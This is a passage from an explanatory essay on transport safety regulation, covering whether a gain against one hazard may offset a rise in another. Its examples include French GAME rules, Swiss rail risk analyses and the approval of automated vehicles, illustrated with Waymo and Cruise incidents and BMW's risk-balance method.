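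The passage on structural weaknesses doesn't require the weakness and the gain to concern the same accident, but a later provision suggests that they should. If a team can't justify that its measures cover all identified risks, it must take compensatory measures that demonstrate safety "à l'égard de chacun des accidents potentiels" (with regard to each potential accident). On this wording, better fire protection does not compensate for a weakness that makes derailments more likely, even though both are collective risks and the ban does not prohibit that exchange.

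### From a global rule to a list of accidents

A team starts from a generic list of potential accidents, which STRMTG publishes in a separate guide and bases on experience with metros, tramways and similar systems. Using a common list makes it harder for the team to hide an increase in one hazard by merging it with others under one heading, but the team can still offset increases against decreases within each heading.

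For each point it has to check, the team then chooses among STRMTG's three means of proof: accepted technical rules, comparison with an existing system, or explicit risk analysis. Binding technical regulations apply in every case. The team can use comparison where no accepted technical rule fits. Explicit risk analysis, the normal choice for innovations, has to deal with each potential accident. The European common safety method also accepts comparison with a reference system. *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains* (2025) quotes the method's condition that the reference system must appropriately cover "one, several or all hazards", so a reference can serve for a single hazard under the European method too.

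STRMTG restricts the choice of reference system so that a team can't pass by matching a poor one. The reference must have run for at least two years without an accident or near miss that revealed a safety defect. It must normally be of the same type, such as a metro for a metro, and it must operate in France or, failing that, in the European Union or a state with equivalent rules. The team must also identify every difference between the rules that applied to the reference and the current rules, and either remove or justify it. STRMTG considers that there is often no comparable system for the way a tramway fits into its streets, because the risk depends on local traffic, speeds and road users.

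A team may use different references for different subsystems, though STRMTG prefers that it use few. It could compare the brakes with those of one line and the signalling with that of another. The project then has no single baseline with a total risk to calculate, so the sum of the changes from the earlier sections has no meaning for the project as a whole. STRMTG does accept that a quantitative analysis may be the best method for a single function.

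Each row of the guide's model table names a subsystem, a component and a point to check, followed by the means of proof, the standard or reference, the gaps, a GAME assessment, any further measures, and whether the item is open or closed. In STRMTG's example row, on obstacle detection in vehicle doors, the team relies on the door standard EN 14752, finds no gap to treat and closes the item. The table has no column for frequencies and no row for a total, so a good result in one row does not reduce a gap in another. STRMTG offers the table only as a model and still requires the underlying hazard and risk analyses.

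For projects that need state authorisation, an approved independent body assesses the method of proof, and state authorities approve the safety files. A team may propose another method, but that method then needs an independent assessment and formal acceptance by the state's inspectors. A project that wanted to rely on a sum of risks would have to persuade both the independent assessor and the inspectors.

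This procedure comes close to a per-hazard criterion, but it can favour the new system. STRMTG asks whether each measure is sufficient, and it treats the accepted technical rules as the minimum level that needs no further justification. Suppose an existing tramway's doors detect trapped hands far more reliably than the standard requires. A new line whose doors only just conform could pass without any offset, even though trapped hands would be more common there, because the team would not have to compare the two lines.

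### Looser wording for automated road transport

STRMTG issued a separate guide for automated shuttles and lorries in December 2021 and revised it in November 2025. The guide reuses much of the wording of the 2011 edition of the guide for metros and tramways. In both texts, the team proves GAME one feared event at a time. If the team can't ensure enough safety for one or more of these events, STRMTG allows "arbitrages" (trade-offs) across a set of them. The 2011 edition limited these trade-offs by banning projects from offsetting collective risks with individual ones, but the road guide does not contain this ban.

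| | Metros and tramways, 2011 | Metros and tramways, 2022 | Automated road transport, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective shortfall against individual gain | refused | refused | not mentioned |
| Structural weakness against another measure | may and must | may and must | may |
| Safety gained by drawing travellers off the road | refused | refused | refused |
| Purely numerical proof for a whole system | not pertinent | not pertinent | not mentioned |
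| Trade-offs across a set of events | allowed within limits | not mentioned | allowed within limits |
| Margin for novelty | not mentioned | not mentioned | required in explicit analysis |

STRMTG gives no reason for leaving out the ban. According to the revision history, the 2025 version added goods transport, so the ban was probably missing from the 2021 version too. STRMTG kept the ban in its February 2022 guide for metros and tramways, issued two months after the 2021 version.

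Two other provisions have some of the same effect. A team that makes a trade-off must consider how acceptable certain types of event are to society, although STRMTG does not list or rank those types. And a team that sets its own safety target because no standard or reference exists must break the target down by level of severity, for instance by setting a maximum number of events per kilometre at each level. In the invented system, the result then depends on how the levels are defined. If all fatal accidents belong to one level, their number falls from 10 to 8.2 per 100 million km, and the system passes. If accidents with many deaths have their own level, their number rises from 0 to 0.2, and the system fails unless the team can justify a trade-off.

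The target must also include a safety margin, which STRMTG does justify on the grounds that the systems are innovative and society is sensitive to any event involving automated driving or collective transport. The guide does not specify its size. In the shuttle example at the start, the new shuttles had a total of 10 against 14 for the old ones. With a 20% margin, the limit would be 11.2 and the new shuttles would pass, but with a 30% margin it would be 9.8 and they would fail. The margin makes "at least equivalent" stricter than the words suggest and covers some of the harm from hazards nobody has listed.

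The team would have to address the overturned-lorry crashes separately, because fewer ordinary collisions would not by themselves show that the shuttles recognise an overturned lorry. STRMTG's *Guide technique relatif à la démonstration « GAME » pour les STRA* (2025), which supplements the road guide, describes two analyses that a team must combine. One works back from each accident to its possible causes, and the other works forward from each function of the vehicle, such as recognising obstacles, to what happens when it fails. The team must also examine any risk found in one analysis using the other. For every risk, the team either applies a recognised standard from another field or defines specific measures and shows that together they reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level.

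Measures against different hazards can also conflict, so a team cannot always reduce each risk as far as possible. In a footnote, STRMTG gives the example of a standard that limits deceleration to prevent falls inside the vehicle, which could be incompatible with the requirements for preventing collisions. The stopping distance from speed v at constant deceleration a is v²/2a. With two illustrative decelerations, a shuttle travelling at 20 km/h needs about 10 metres to stop at 1.5 m/s² and about 3 metres at 5 m/s². At the lower rate it would hit a child who steps out 6 metres ahead, while at the higher rate standing passengers may fall.

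STRMTG requires the standards for different hazards to be compatible, so a team can't just apply the standard for each. If it has to combine several standards, or add measures to a standard, to cover one dangerous situation, it must explicitly analyse how often each situation occurs and how badly people are hurt. The team then needs the same weights and frequencies that go into the total. A limited trade-off is unavoidable in this case, and the team should publish the figures behind it. For example, braking gently in normal service and hard only when a collision is imminent would reduce the conflict but not remove it.

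### Gaps in railway practice

SNCF, the French national railway company, applies GAME to changes in its organisation and operations as well as to equipment. *Preparing and guiding changes concerning operational safety* (Neveu, 2014) describes SNCF's three-stage method. Staff first describe the existing and planned situations and compare them to see which activities the change affects. They then choose measures to reduce the differences and risks, and check in advance that the result will be at least equivalent. Finally, they put the change into service, follow it up and check again, including the activities they had assumed would not change. By 2014, about 500 managers and safety experts had received training in the method.

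The comparison depends on an accurate description of the existing situation. Neveu, who was responsible for organisational and human factors at SNCF, reports a case in which the written rules would have given the wrong baseline. The rules required train drivers who saw people in the danger zone on or near the tracks to trigger a radio warning signal, which disrupts traffic considerably. If the danger was not imminent, the rules required them to do nothing. Managers believed that drivers triggered the signal too often and planned a third option, a spoken message to other drivers and signallers, for cases where people were not yet on or close to the tracks but might go there.

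Before the rule changed, SNCF's ergonomists interviewed and observed drivers and classified 76 intrusions by what the driver did. In 9 of them (12%), drivers triggered the warning signal, and the urgency justified almost all of these signals. In 36 (47%), drivers gave a spoken alert, which the rules did not allow. In the other 31 (41%), they gave no alert because they saw no imminent or probable danger. Neveu concludes that under the new rule drivers would have triggered the warning signal as often as before, and might have given spoken alerts in some cases where they had previously given no alert.

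The study shows how offsetting can go wrong when the baseline is the rulebook rather than actual practice. An analyst using that baseline would have credited the change with many new spoken alerts, and might have set them against a loss elsewhere, such as fewer full warnings. But drivers were already giving most of these alerts, so a largely fictitious gain would have been used to offset a real loss. Before anyone uses a gain to justify an increase in another hazard, they should check that people aren't already producing it informally.

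Neveu describes other obstacles. Safety analysts have very little time, most changes have aims other than safety, and some project managers pressure the analysts. He also lists effects of a change that appear late, which a comparison on the first day would miss. For example, a procedure that suits a station with 5 trains a day may remain in force when there are 10, and a new organisation may work well until experienced staff retire.

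Remote driving of freight trains is a larger change, because it removes the driver from the cab. *Operational risk assessment of railway remote driving system* (Boussif et al., 2023) bases its assessment on GAME, with the driver in the cab as the baseline. It compares remote driving with the procedures in the driver's handbook, looking for dangerous situations that remote driving creates and hazards that arise where remote driving can't fully comply with the handbook. From these it derives measures and safety requirements meant to keep safety at least equivalent to that with a driver on board.

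Two other projects show where such gaps are likely to lie. Michel, Richard and Berdal (2024), who worked on a new control desk for remote train drivers in France, name the loss and degradation of the driver's senses as one of the main problems. *D38.1 Training guidelines operational guidelines and instructions training material* (2026), from the European research programme Europe's Rail, reports that trainees learned the basic skills of remote driving quickly but still had difficulty with situational awareness, estimating distances and braking to stop at a given place. The proposed remedies, better technology and more focused training, act on the hazards that remote driving makes worse, much like the structural and operating measures that STRMTG accepts as compensation.

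A pure sum would also count in favour of remote driving that the driver can no longer die in the cab when a train hits a lorry at a level crossing. In a gap analysis, this gain doesn't offset the risk that a remote driver misjudges a braking distance. However, using the handbook as the baseline has a weakness, because Neveu's study shows that drivers do useful things that no handbook prescribes. A comparison with the handbook alone won't show whether a remote driver can still do them.

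### Swiss comparisons that do add up the risks

Swiss authorities have used the kind of exchange between road and rail that STRMTG excludes. The Simplon was the only Swiss pass road on which lorries carried dangerous goods, and about 30 did so each day. Inspectors found faults in more than 30% of checks and took two lorries a week off the road. Parliament asked for a risk analysis before any ban. *Risk management framework for inland transport of dangerous goods* (Gaschen, 2022), a presentation for the Swiss Federal Office of Transport, compares the existing situation with moving these goods by rail wherever possible.

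The risk to people hardly changed, and Gaschen concludes that it could not justify the shift. The risk to lakes and rivers did change. The figures give the expected area of polluted surface water per year:

| | Before (m²) | After (m²) | Change (m²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 931 | 212 | −719 |
| Rail | 231 | 294 | +63 |
| Both | 1,162 | 506 | −656 |

Gaschen values each square metre at 750 Swiss francs, so the road risk falls by about 539,000 francs a year and the rail risk rises by about 47,000, a net reduction of 492,000. (The slides give the net reduction as 49% by adding the percentage changes for road and rail; calculated from the areas, it is 56%.) The price per square metre doesn't affect the direction of the result, since it multiplies both sides. This offset is easier to defend than one between injuries and deaths because the harm that grows and the harm that shrinks are of the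 same kind, so no severity weight is needed.

The total does not show that the environmental risk from rail on the Alpine section was already in the "not acceptable" category before the shift and stayed there. Under a per-hazard criterion, the project would fail on the rail increase alone. Gaschen also warns that the data are weak and that the study ignored existing protection on the road, such as retention basins and guard rails, so it probably overstated the gain. But the result would reverse only if the road gain were less than about an eleventh of the estimate, or the rail increase more than eleven times as large.

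The French and Swiss positions differ partly because they address different questions. In Switzerland, the shift from road to rail was itself the decision, so leaving out its effect on the road would have made the analysis pointless. In France, the team has to prove that a particular tramway is safe, and the shift is a side effect that could be used to excuse a poor design. The framework that Gaschen applies also doesn't allow a change to be accepted on total risk alone. Its five principles include that a change must not introduce new uncontrolled risks and must not unduly transfer risk to particular people or communities. Gaschen finds that the shift exposes no new groups. The only evidence against uncontrolled risk transfer is that the authorities regularly update their risk survey and would detect an increase, which is a weaker safeguard than preventing one.

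The signalling department of the Swiss Federal Railways applies a limit to each person's risk before it considers the total. *A possible universal approach for risk assessments* (Bianco, Mariani and Schlatter, 2016) uses the French terms with other meanings. "Collective risk" is the frequency of a hazard multiplied by its severity, for everyone together, and "individual risk" is the risk that one person bears. The department first spreads the risk over the people exposed, such as regular commuters and train drivers. If a commuter's risk of death exceeds 10⁻⁵ a year, or a driver's exceeds 10⁻⁴, the railway must take measures whatever they cost. The driver's limit is higher because a driver has more influence over whether an accident happens.

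The department compares costs and benefits only below these limits. It converts the risk to everyone into money, with a higher value for passengers than for drivers and an extra weight that grows with the square root of an accident's severity. A measure is worthwhile if it reduces this sum by more than the measure costs.

The Swiss limits block some offsets that the French ban would allow, and the French ban blocks some that the Swiss limits would allow. Suppose a change lowers the yearly risk of 100,000 commuters from 0.8 to 0.3 in 100,000 and raises that of 500 drivers from 0.8 to 1.6 in 10,000. It prevents 0.5 deaths a year among commuters and causes 0.04 among drivers, a net reduction of 0.46. The Swiss check still requires measures for the drivers, because their risk is above the limit. If all these deaths came from accidents that hurt one person, the French ban would not apply. But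 the ban could block a small rise in derailments, spread over many commuters, even if each commuter's risk stayed far below the Swiss limit. Bianco and colleagues report that passengers' risk is usually acceptable, while railway workers more often face unacceptable risks.

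## New kinds of crash in automated driving

An automated car can crash in ways that no human driver does. Regulators who compare automated cars with human drivers still compare total risk, but they have added duties that apply whatever the total is.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) made a positive risk balance a condition for licensing. Under its rule 2, licensing is justifiable only if automated systems promise "at least a diminution in harm compared with human driving". Under rule 3, "technologically unavoidable residual risks" don't count against introducing the vehicles if the balance is fundamentally positive. A regulator who follows both rules checks whether total harm falls and, if it does, accepts the crashes that remain, including new kinds of crash. The regulator also has to rely on a forecast, because rule 2 is based on what the systems promise.

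Under rule 3, new kinds of crash are acceptable only if they are "unavoidable". Under rule 5, manufacturers should prevent accidents wherever this is practically possible, using every option from better sensors and brakes to restricting where the vehicle may drive. Rule 11 requires them to keep improving vehicles they have already delivered. The shuttles that drive into overturned lorries have a positive balance, but that would not be enough if adding a sensor or keeping the shuttles off fast roads would prevent these crashes. If no available technology could prevent them, they would be acceptable under rule 3 until one could.

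The commission interprets Rule 9, which prohibits offsetting victims against one another, to mean that a car must not sacrifice one person in an emergency to save several others. Programming that lowers the total number of injuries may still be justifiable if it reduces the risk to every road user equally, because nobody knows beforehand who will be hurt. The commission compares this with vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify in advance.

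Even so, the commission does not think that a net gain in safety excuses an individual death. Its example is an airbag that inflates improperly and kills someone. The death remains a wrong, but the manufacturer is not liable if it did everything that could reasonably be expected to minimise such risks. The lives that airbags save elsewhere don't substitute for the effort to prevent that particular failure.

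### What European and UN rules require besides a lower total

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes a global-equivalence criterion in its definition of "unreasonable" risk. Risk is unreasonable if its overall level for occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. Equal overall risk is therefore acceptable.

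An annex then requires the vehicle to detect and respond to lost cargo, road works, accidents, police officers and emergency vehicles, and to interact safely with emergency personnel. It must also cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical situations in the conditions for which it was designed, recognise its own faults and bring itself to a safe stop. The shuttles would probably fail the first requirement, since an overturned lorry is the kind of obstacle the annex describes, and their lower total would not make up for this. A crash type that nobody could reasonably foresee would breach none of these requirements, so only the overall level of risk would count against it.

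The annex also addresses the conflict between protecting standing passengers and avoiding collisions. Where no specific traffic rule applies, vehicles with standing or unrestrained passengers may not exceed a combined horizontal acceleration of 2.4 m/s² except in emergencies.

In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) left the definition of unreasonable risk unchanged but lifted the limit of 1,500 registrations a year per vehicle type for cars that park themselves. In return, these cars must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles in their path, and a reduction in risk elsewhere cannot make up for a collision. This requirement is realistic because the cars may not exceed 30 km/h and can stop within a few metres. It would be much harder to meet on a motorway.

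The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, *UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, the system must be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver and must not create unreasonable risk for occupants or other road users. Manufacturers must also have an audited safety management system, show that their test environments are credible, record safety data in the vehicle and monitor performance after launch, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

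A competent and careful driver is a stricter baseline than today's traffic, which includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Suppose drunkenness, tiredness and distraction caused 40% of the harm in the old shuttle fleet. With careful drivers, the fleet's total harm would have been 8.4 instead of 14, and the new shuttles, with 10, would fail.

Whether a manufacturer can offset one hazard against another also depends on how it uses this baseline. Under a proposed amendment to the guidance on the UN rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the manufacturer would have to explain how it determines and applies the "competent and careful driver". It could use data on a population of drivers, a comparison of behaviour, or both, and no approach would count as better than another. If it used crash data for a population, the lorry crashes would be counted only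 as part of a total. If it instead asked how a careful driver would behave in each situation, the shuttles would fail, because any careful driver would brake for an overturned lorry.

The UN texts rely less on fixed tests than older vehicle rules do. A co-chair of the drafting group said they rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria (minutes of a March 2026 meeting, reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs). If a kind of crash is missing from the manufacturer's safety case, the main protection is monitoring, which works only after such a crash or a near miss has happened.

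Engineers also use two ISO standards that start from individual hazards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise even though nothing is broken, for instance when a camera works as designed but the software doesn't recognise what it sees. The overturned lorry falls under ISO 21448. Manufacturers have to meet such standards and also show a positive balance.

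### How a manufacturer forecasts the balance

BMW has developed a method for estimating the risk balance before a system goes on sale. Its engineers first measure the safety of today's driving as the average distance between crashes. For fatal crashes on German motorways, this distance varied between 591 and 782 million km from year to year. To keep a system from passing by luck, they set the target two standard deviations above the average of several years, and they recommend a further safety factor when the data are weak.

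Applying a global-equivalence criterion also requires choosing which human crashes to count. A system that drives no faster than 130 km/h prevents crashes at 180 km/h by never going that fast, so these belong in the baseline even though the system could not have been driving at the time. The baseline also includes cars with automatic emergency braking, so it becomes harder to beat as more cars have it.

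The engineers then divide the target among traffic scenarios, so that each has its own limit on crashes, and simulate every scenario twice, once with a model of a human driver and once with the automated system. Two things can change. The system may meet a situation more or less often than a driver would, and it may be more or less likely to crash when it does. A simplified version of the sum is

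N′ = N₁r₁q₁ + N₂r₂q₂ + … + Nₙrₙqₙ

Here Nᵢ is the number of human crashes in scenario i according to national statistics, rᵢ is how often the system meets the scenario relative to a driver, and qᵢ is its chance of crashing there, also relative to a driver. N′ is the forecast number of crashes for the automated cars. With invented figures for 100 million km:

| Scenario | Human crashes | Frequency ratio r | Crash chance ratio q | Automated crashes |
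|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing in on the vehicle ahead | 50 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Another car cuts in | 20 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 12 |
| Changing lanes | 20 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Reaching the end of a traffic jam | 10 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 11 |
| Total | 100 | | | 51 |

BMW's own example, a motorway system that hands control back to the driver when it can't continue, fits this pattern. In the simulation, its chance of crashing when another car cut in was 57.3% lower than a driver's, but cars cut in more often because the system kept a larger gap. It did no better than a driver, or slightly worse, at the end of a traffic jam and when a pedestrian crossed the motorway. Overall, the engineers forecast 31.8% fewer crashes and concluded that the system would probably achieve a positive balance.

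The 31.8% figure counts crashes of any severity. To estimate harm, an analyst has to multiply the number of crashes in each scenario by the risk of injury at the simulated impact speeds. Changes in crashes and harm can differ. In the pedestrian scenario, for example, crashes became less severe but not rarer. The engineers say the method allows a breakdown by injury severity, but the 31.8% figure does not include one.

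The sum can count new kinds of crash as zero. If the driver doesn't take over when asked, BMW's example system brakes gently to a standstill in its own lane on a motorway. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so national statistics contain no such crashes. N is then zero, which makes the product N × r × q zero too, however dangerous the manoeuvre is. In the simulation, however, crashes increased when the car stopped like this and no driver took over. The engineers reply that technical measures will make these stops so rare that they matter little to overall safety.

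They may be right, but the stops need a row of their own, calculated in a different way:

crashes = distance × stops per km × chance of a crash per stop

If the car makes one such stop every 100,000 km and 1% of the stops end in a crash, there will be 1,000 stops and 10 crashes over 100 million km, which raises the forecast from 51 crashes to 61. The balance stays positive until 4.9% of stops end in a crash. A manufacturer can find out how often its own system stops, and BMW's engineers recommend taking such frequencies from data on the system instead of accident records.

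An overturned lorry can be left out of the sum even earlier. The sum has no row for it unless someone has put one into the simulator. Even then, the failure shows up only if the simulator reproduces the errors of the cameras and the software that interprets their images.

BMW's method helps here because one of its objectives is that the risks the system avoids must exceed the risks it causes. A manufacturer who lists the two separately has to include every kind of crash among the risks it causes, with a rate and an upper limit. The method does not yet specify how to combine results from different fields, for example whether fewer rear-end crashes could offset a greater risk from hackers.

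### A separate limit for new kinds of crash

Separate limits are another way to keep new crash types from being hidden in the overall total. *Macroscopic Safety Requirements for Highly Automated Driving* (Junietz, Steininger and Winner, 2019) applies GAMAB to automated cars on German motorways and sets different limits for the cars' users and for other road users.

Users may face slightly more risk than today, because they choose the technology and benefit from it. Their limit is 2.15 deaths per billion km, and the figures behind it imply a current rate of about 1.5. Junietz and his co-authors regard new types of accident affecting other road users, such as those caused by systematic software failures or cyberattacks, as "extraordinarily critical", since people would blame the automated cars for them even if the total number of accidents fell. The new risk to any one person outside the automated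 cars should stay below 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per year, or one in four million.

That person's risk depends on how many automated cars are around. If they make up a share µ of traffic, and a person travels 4,000 km a year on motorways, then the cars may cause new kinds of fatal crash at a rate of at most

2.5 × 10⁻⁷ / (4,000 × µ) = 6.25 × 10⁻¹¹ / µ deaths per km

At a 1% share of traffic, the cap allows 6.25 deaths per billion km, four times the current rate for all fatal crashes, so it has no practical effect. At a 50% share, it allows 0.125, about a twelfth of the current rate. The invented shuttles cause 2 deaths per billion km by driving into lorries. If the same cap applied to them, and the victims were all other road users, a fleet with 1% of traffic would pass and one with more than about 3% would fail, even with identical software. This seems reasonable, since a small fleet exposes few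 people to the failure, but it means a manufacturer has to fix the failure before expanding the fleet.

The limit's weak point is its justification. Junietz and colleagues base it on how much involuntary risk people accepted in studies that mostly date from the 1970s and 1980s, and divide that level by four because life has become safer since. They also leave out what other road users gain from fewer ordinary crashes, because they think people won't acknowledge that gain until it is undeniable. The limit is therefore a prediction of what the public will tolerate. A regulator who wanted only to minimise deaths would have no reason to treat a death in a new kind of crash differently from any other.

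A regulator might still want the cap because the rates of new crash types are so uncertain. That uncertainty is also a good argument for the French ban on offsetting collective risks. The paper comes close to this argument when it calls for the risks of automation to be orders of magnitude lower than existing individual risks, so that nobody can doubt the positive balance. It compares this with seat belts and airbags, which also occasionally injure people.

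### What fleet data show for each type of crash

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, has published a peer-reviewed study comparing its crashes over 56.7 million miles with no one at the wheel to those of human drivers. Its researchers took Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the US road safety regulator, matched the human figures to the same cities, kinds of road and kinds of vehicle, and sorted the crashes into eleven types.

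The clearest gain was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, with 96% fewer injury crashes (95% interval: 87% to 99%) and 91% fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated (76% to 98%). Injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, and those involving only one vehicle, also fell by a statistically significant amount. The data did not show a clear gain for the other types, such as rear-end collisions. No type showed a statistically significant increase.

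For all types together, crashes with serious or fatal injuries fell by 85%, but the interval is wide, from 39% to 99%, because there were so few of these crashes. The evidence that Waymo's cars reduce injuries is strong even though the researchers work for the company, because the crash reports are public and outsiders can repeat the count. The evidence on fatal crashes is weak because the distance is too short. Americans drive about 100 million miles or slightly fewer for every death, so human drivers would have caused less than one death on average over the same distance.

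The results by crash type make an offset less of a worry, since Waymo's gain does not come from decreases in one type masking increases in another. But the eleven types come from databases of human crashes, and none is specific to failures peculiar to automated cars. If an automated car stops for no good reason and the driver behind runs into it, the crash counts as an ordinary front-to-rear collision. Ten such crashes could be offset by ten avoided front-to-rear collisions, leaving the total for that type unchanged. "No significant increase in any type" therefore doesn't rule out new kinds of crash. To find them, an analyst would have to sort the same crashes again by what the automated system did wrong.

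### Failures that crash statistics barely register

A new kind of failure can have little effect on crash counts, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows. A car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi from Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked but ran her over, then stopped. Its software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi pulled over, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres), trapped underneath. She survived with severe injuries.

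In crash statistics, this is one pedestrian crash with one serious injury, started by a human driver. The car's second movement doesn't change the number of crashes, and it adds little to total harm unless the analyst compares the pedestrian's injuries with those she would have had if the car had stayed still. But every other Cruise car ran similar software and might have done the same. A human driver who knew that someone was lying under the car would normally not have moved.

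The California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless operation on 24 October 2023. It cited the safety of the vehicles and alleged that Cruise had misrepresented safety information, so the suspension was not a response to a single hazard alone. Cruise soon stopped driverless operation nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the taxi service in December 2024.

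The case also shows a problem with lists of duties. Under the European regulation, a vehicle that has been in an accident must aim to stop and reach a safe, stationary condition, which can mean moving to the safest possible place. Pulling over is usually right after a minor collision, because a stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard. A manufacturer could program that behaviour in good faith and still cause this crash, unless the car could also detect a person underneath it.

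Other failures cause harm without a crash. By August 2023, San Francisco's fire department had recorded dozens of incidents in which driverless cars obstructed its crews, for instance by stopping in front of fire engines or driving into emergency scenes. If a patient dies because a taxi blocked the street and the ambulance arrived three minutes late, the death appears in no crash database. A comparison of crashes therefore counts this hazard as zero for both automated and human drivers, although human drivers cause far fewer such conflicts, since most of them understand a firefighter's gestures. The European duty to respond properly to emergency vehicles and personnel covers the hazard without requiring an estimate of the deaths it causes.

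On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights across large parts of the city, and many Waymo cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request for confirmation. So many requests came in at once that the answers were late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. The company suspended its service that evening and resumed it the next day.

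The new element was that the cars hesitated together, for the same reason, when fire crews needed clear streets. No single car did anything very dangerous, and it is not unusual for a driver to hesitate at a dark junction. Testing one car at one dark junction would not have revealed the problem, because the delay came from the queue of requests. A manufacturer that reports which services its cars share should therefore also ask what happens when each of them, such as the remote staff or the mobile network, is overloaded. The European regulation includes connectivity problems among the critical situations a vehicle must handle, but its duties mostly concern the individual vehicle's behaviour.

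### Does waiting cost lives?

The best-known argument for accepting new kinds of crash is that delaying automated cars also leads to deaths. *The Enemy of Good* (2017), by Kalra and Groves of the RAND Corporation, compared two policies for the United States. One allowed automated cars to go on sale when they were 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other required them to be 75% or 90% safer. The first policy saved more lives in most of the simulated futures, and over several decades the difference could reach hundreds of thousands of lives. This is partly because engineers use the experience gained from cars on the road to improve them.

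Junietz and colleagues support the argument with the history of aviation. Each new generation of airliners at first had a higher rate of fatal accidents than the generation already in service, but after five to ten years it had the lowest rate. Airlines could never have tested the new aircraft enough to prove beforehand that they were safer. Junietz and colleagues therefore suggest that society should tolerate a temporary increase in fatal accidents when automated cars arrive. The increase would be one standard deviation in the yearly figures, or about 23 fatal accidents a year on German motorways. In exchange, the cars should eventually do clearly better than the long-term trend.

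This offset sets more deaths now against fewer later. It goes beyond what the German rules and the RAND policy allow, since both require the cars to be safer from the start. People who die in the first years can't share in the later benefit. A regulator who accepts such an offset should at least have good reason to expect the improvement.

A more basic objection is that a regulator can't tell when a car is 10% safer. Deaths are so rare that no manufacturer can drive far enough before launch to measure their rate, as the earlier arithmetic showed. BMW's engineers give the example of a manufacturer that sells 5,000 automated cars a year, each driving 5,000 km a year on motorways in automated mode. After five years, the fleet would have driven about 310 million km and, at today's rates, had about 280 crashes, 33 of them with injuries and probably none fatal. The manufacturer could therefore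 show a large improvement in crashes of all kinds within a few years, but not a 10% improvement in deaths.

This weakens the argument for an early launch but doesn't refute it. If nobody can measure the total before launch, a 90% improvement is as impossible to verify as a 10% one, and waiting longer doesn't solve the problem. But nobody can tell a small gain from a small loss either, so a regulator who aims for 10% will sometimes approve a car that is worse than a human driver. A target well above the baseline, such as BMW's, gives some protection from that mistake.

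The other reply is that the argument about waiting applies to the whole technology and has little bearing on a particular failure that engineers know how to fix. Suppose a new kind of crash would take six months to fix, and automated cars would eventually prevent 50 deaths a year in some region. If the fix delays the entire spread of the technology by six months, it eventually leads to about 25 additional deaths. If it delays only the manufacturer's first small fleet, with 1% of the eventual traffic, and the manufacturer then catches up, the expected number is about 0.25. Defenders of an early launch have to show that the first case is the realistic one. For a software change, the second is usually more plausible, and the manufacturer can often keep the cars running in the meantime on roads where the failure can't occur.

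Much of the case for launching early is also that manufacturers learn from experience, and a manufacturer that leaves a known pattern of crashes unfixed is not learning. The argument therefore supports accepting failures that nobody had found before launch, but only weakly supports accepting known failures that could be removed at reasonable cost. The German commission's rules make a similar distinction, since they allow a positive balance to justify only unavoidable risks.

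Junietz and his co-authors propose limiting the number of cars sold at first, publishing statistics on their performance, and updating the software whenever a critical situation is discovered. A small fleet keeps the risk to other road users low while the uncertainty is greatest, and the cars' users have chosen to accept that uncertainty. It also slows learning, because a small fleet encounters rare situations less often. A reasonable compromise is to let the fleet grow as the upper limits on the rates of its new kinds of crash fall, and to pause growth when a new crash pattern appears until the manufacturer has dealt with it.

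## Harm that moves from one group of people to another

Different hazards hurt different people. Derailments mostly kill passengers, while pedestrian strikes kill people outside the train. So when one hazard grows and another shrinks, harm often moves from one group to another. Safety researchers call this risk transfer. For example, slowing trains in a storm protects passengers from derailments but exposes station staff to more assaults.

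Goodall (2021), in *Potential Crash Rate Benchmarks for Automated Vehicles*, describes an automated vehicle that kills 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. It saves 900 lives on balance, yet it may not be acceptable. Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give a more extreme hypothetical in which road deaths fall by half, but every remaining victim is a child getting on or off a school bus. They concede that this is probably too specific ever to happen. Both cases have a positive risk balance because total deaths fall.

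A per-hazard criterion doesn't prevent such transfers either. Suppose that pedestrian strikes kill 90 adults and 10 children a year, and that a new system changes these figures to 60 and 25. Total deaths from pedestrian strikes fall from 100 to 85, but child deaths more than double. To find a transfer, an analyst also has to break down the results by victim group, as the British rail regulator does.

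Goodall's American figures for 2008 to 2017 show how easily a total can hide one. Buses killed 0.015 of their own occupants per 100 million passenger-miles and cars killed 0.28, so people on the bus were almost 20 times safer. But per 100 million vehicle-miles, buses killed 1.6 people outside the vehicle and cars 0.8. Whether outsiders gain when travellers switch from cars to buses depends on how full the buses are. With an assumed 1.5 people per car, the results per 100 million passenger-miles are as follows:

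| | Occupants killed | Outsiders killed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car with 1.5 people | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.81 |
| Bus with 2.5 people | 0.015 | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Bus with 10 people | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.18 |

Everyone gains when ten people are on board. When between two and three are on board, total harm still falls, but only because the passengers gain more than the outsiders lose.

### Rules that protect each group

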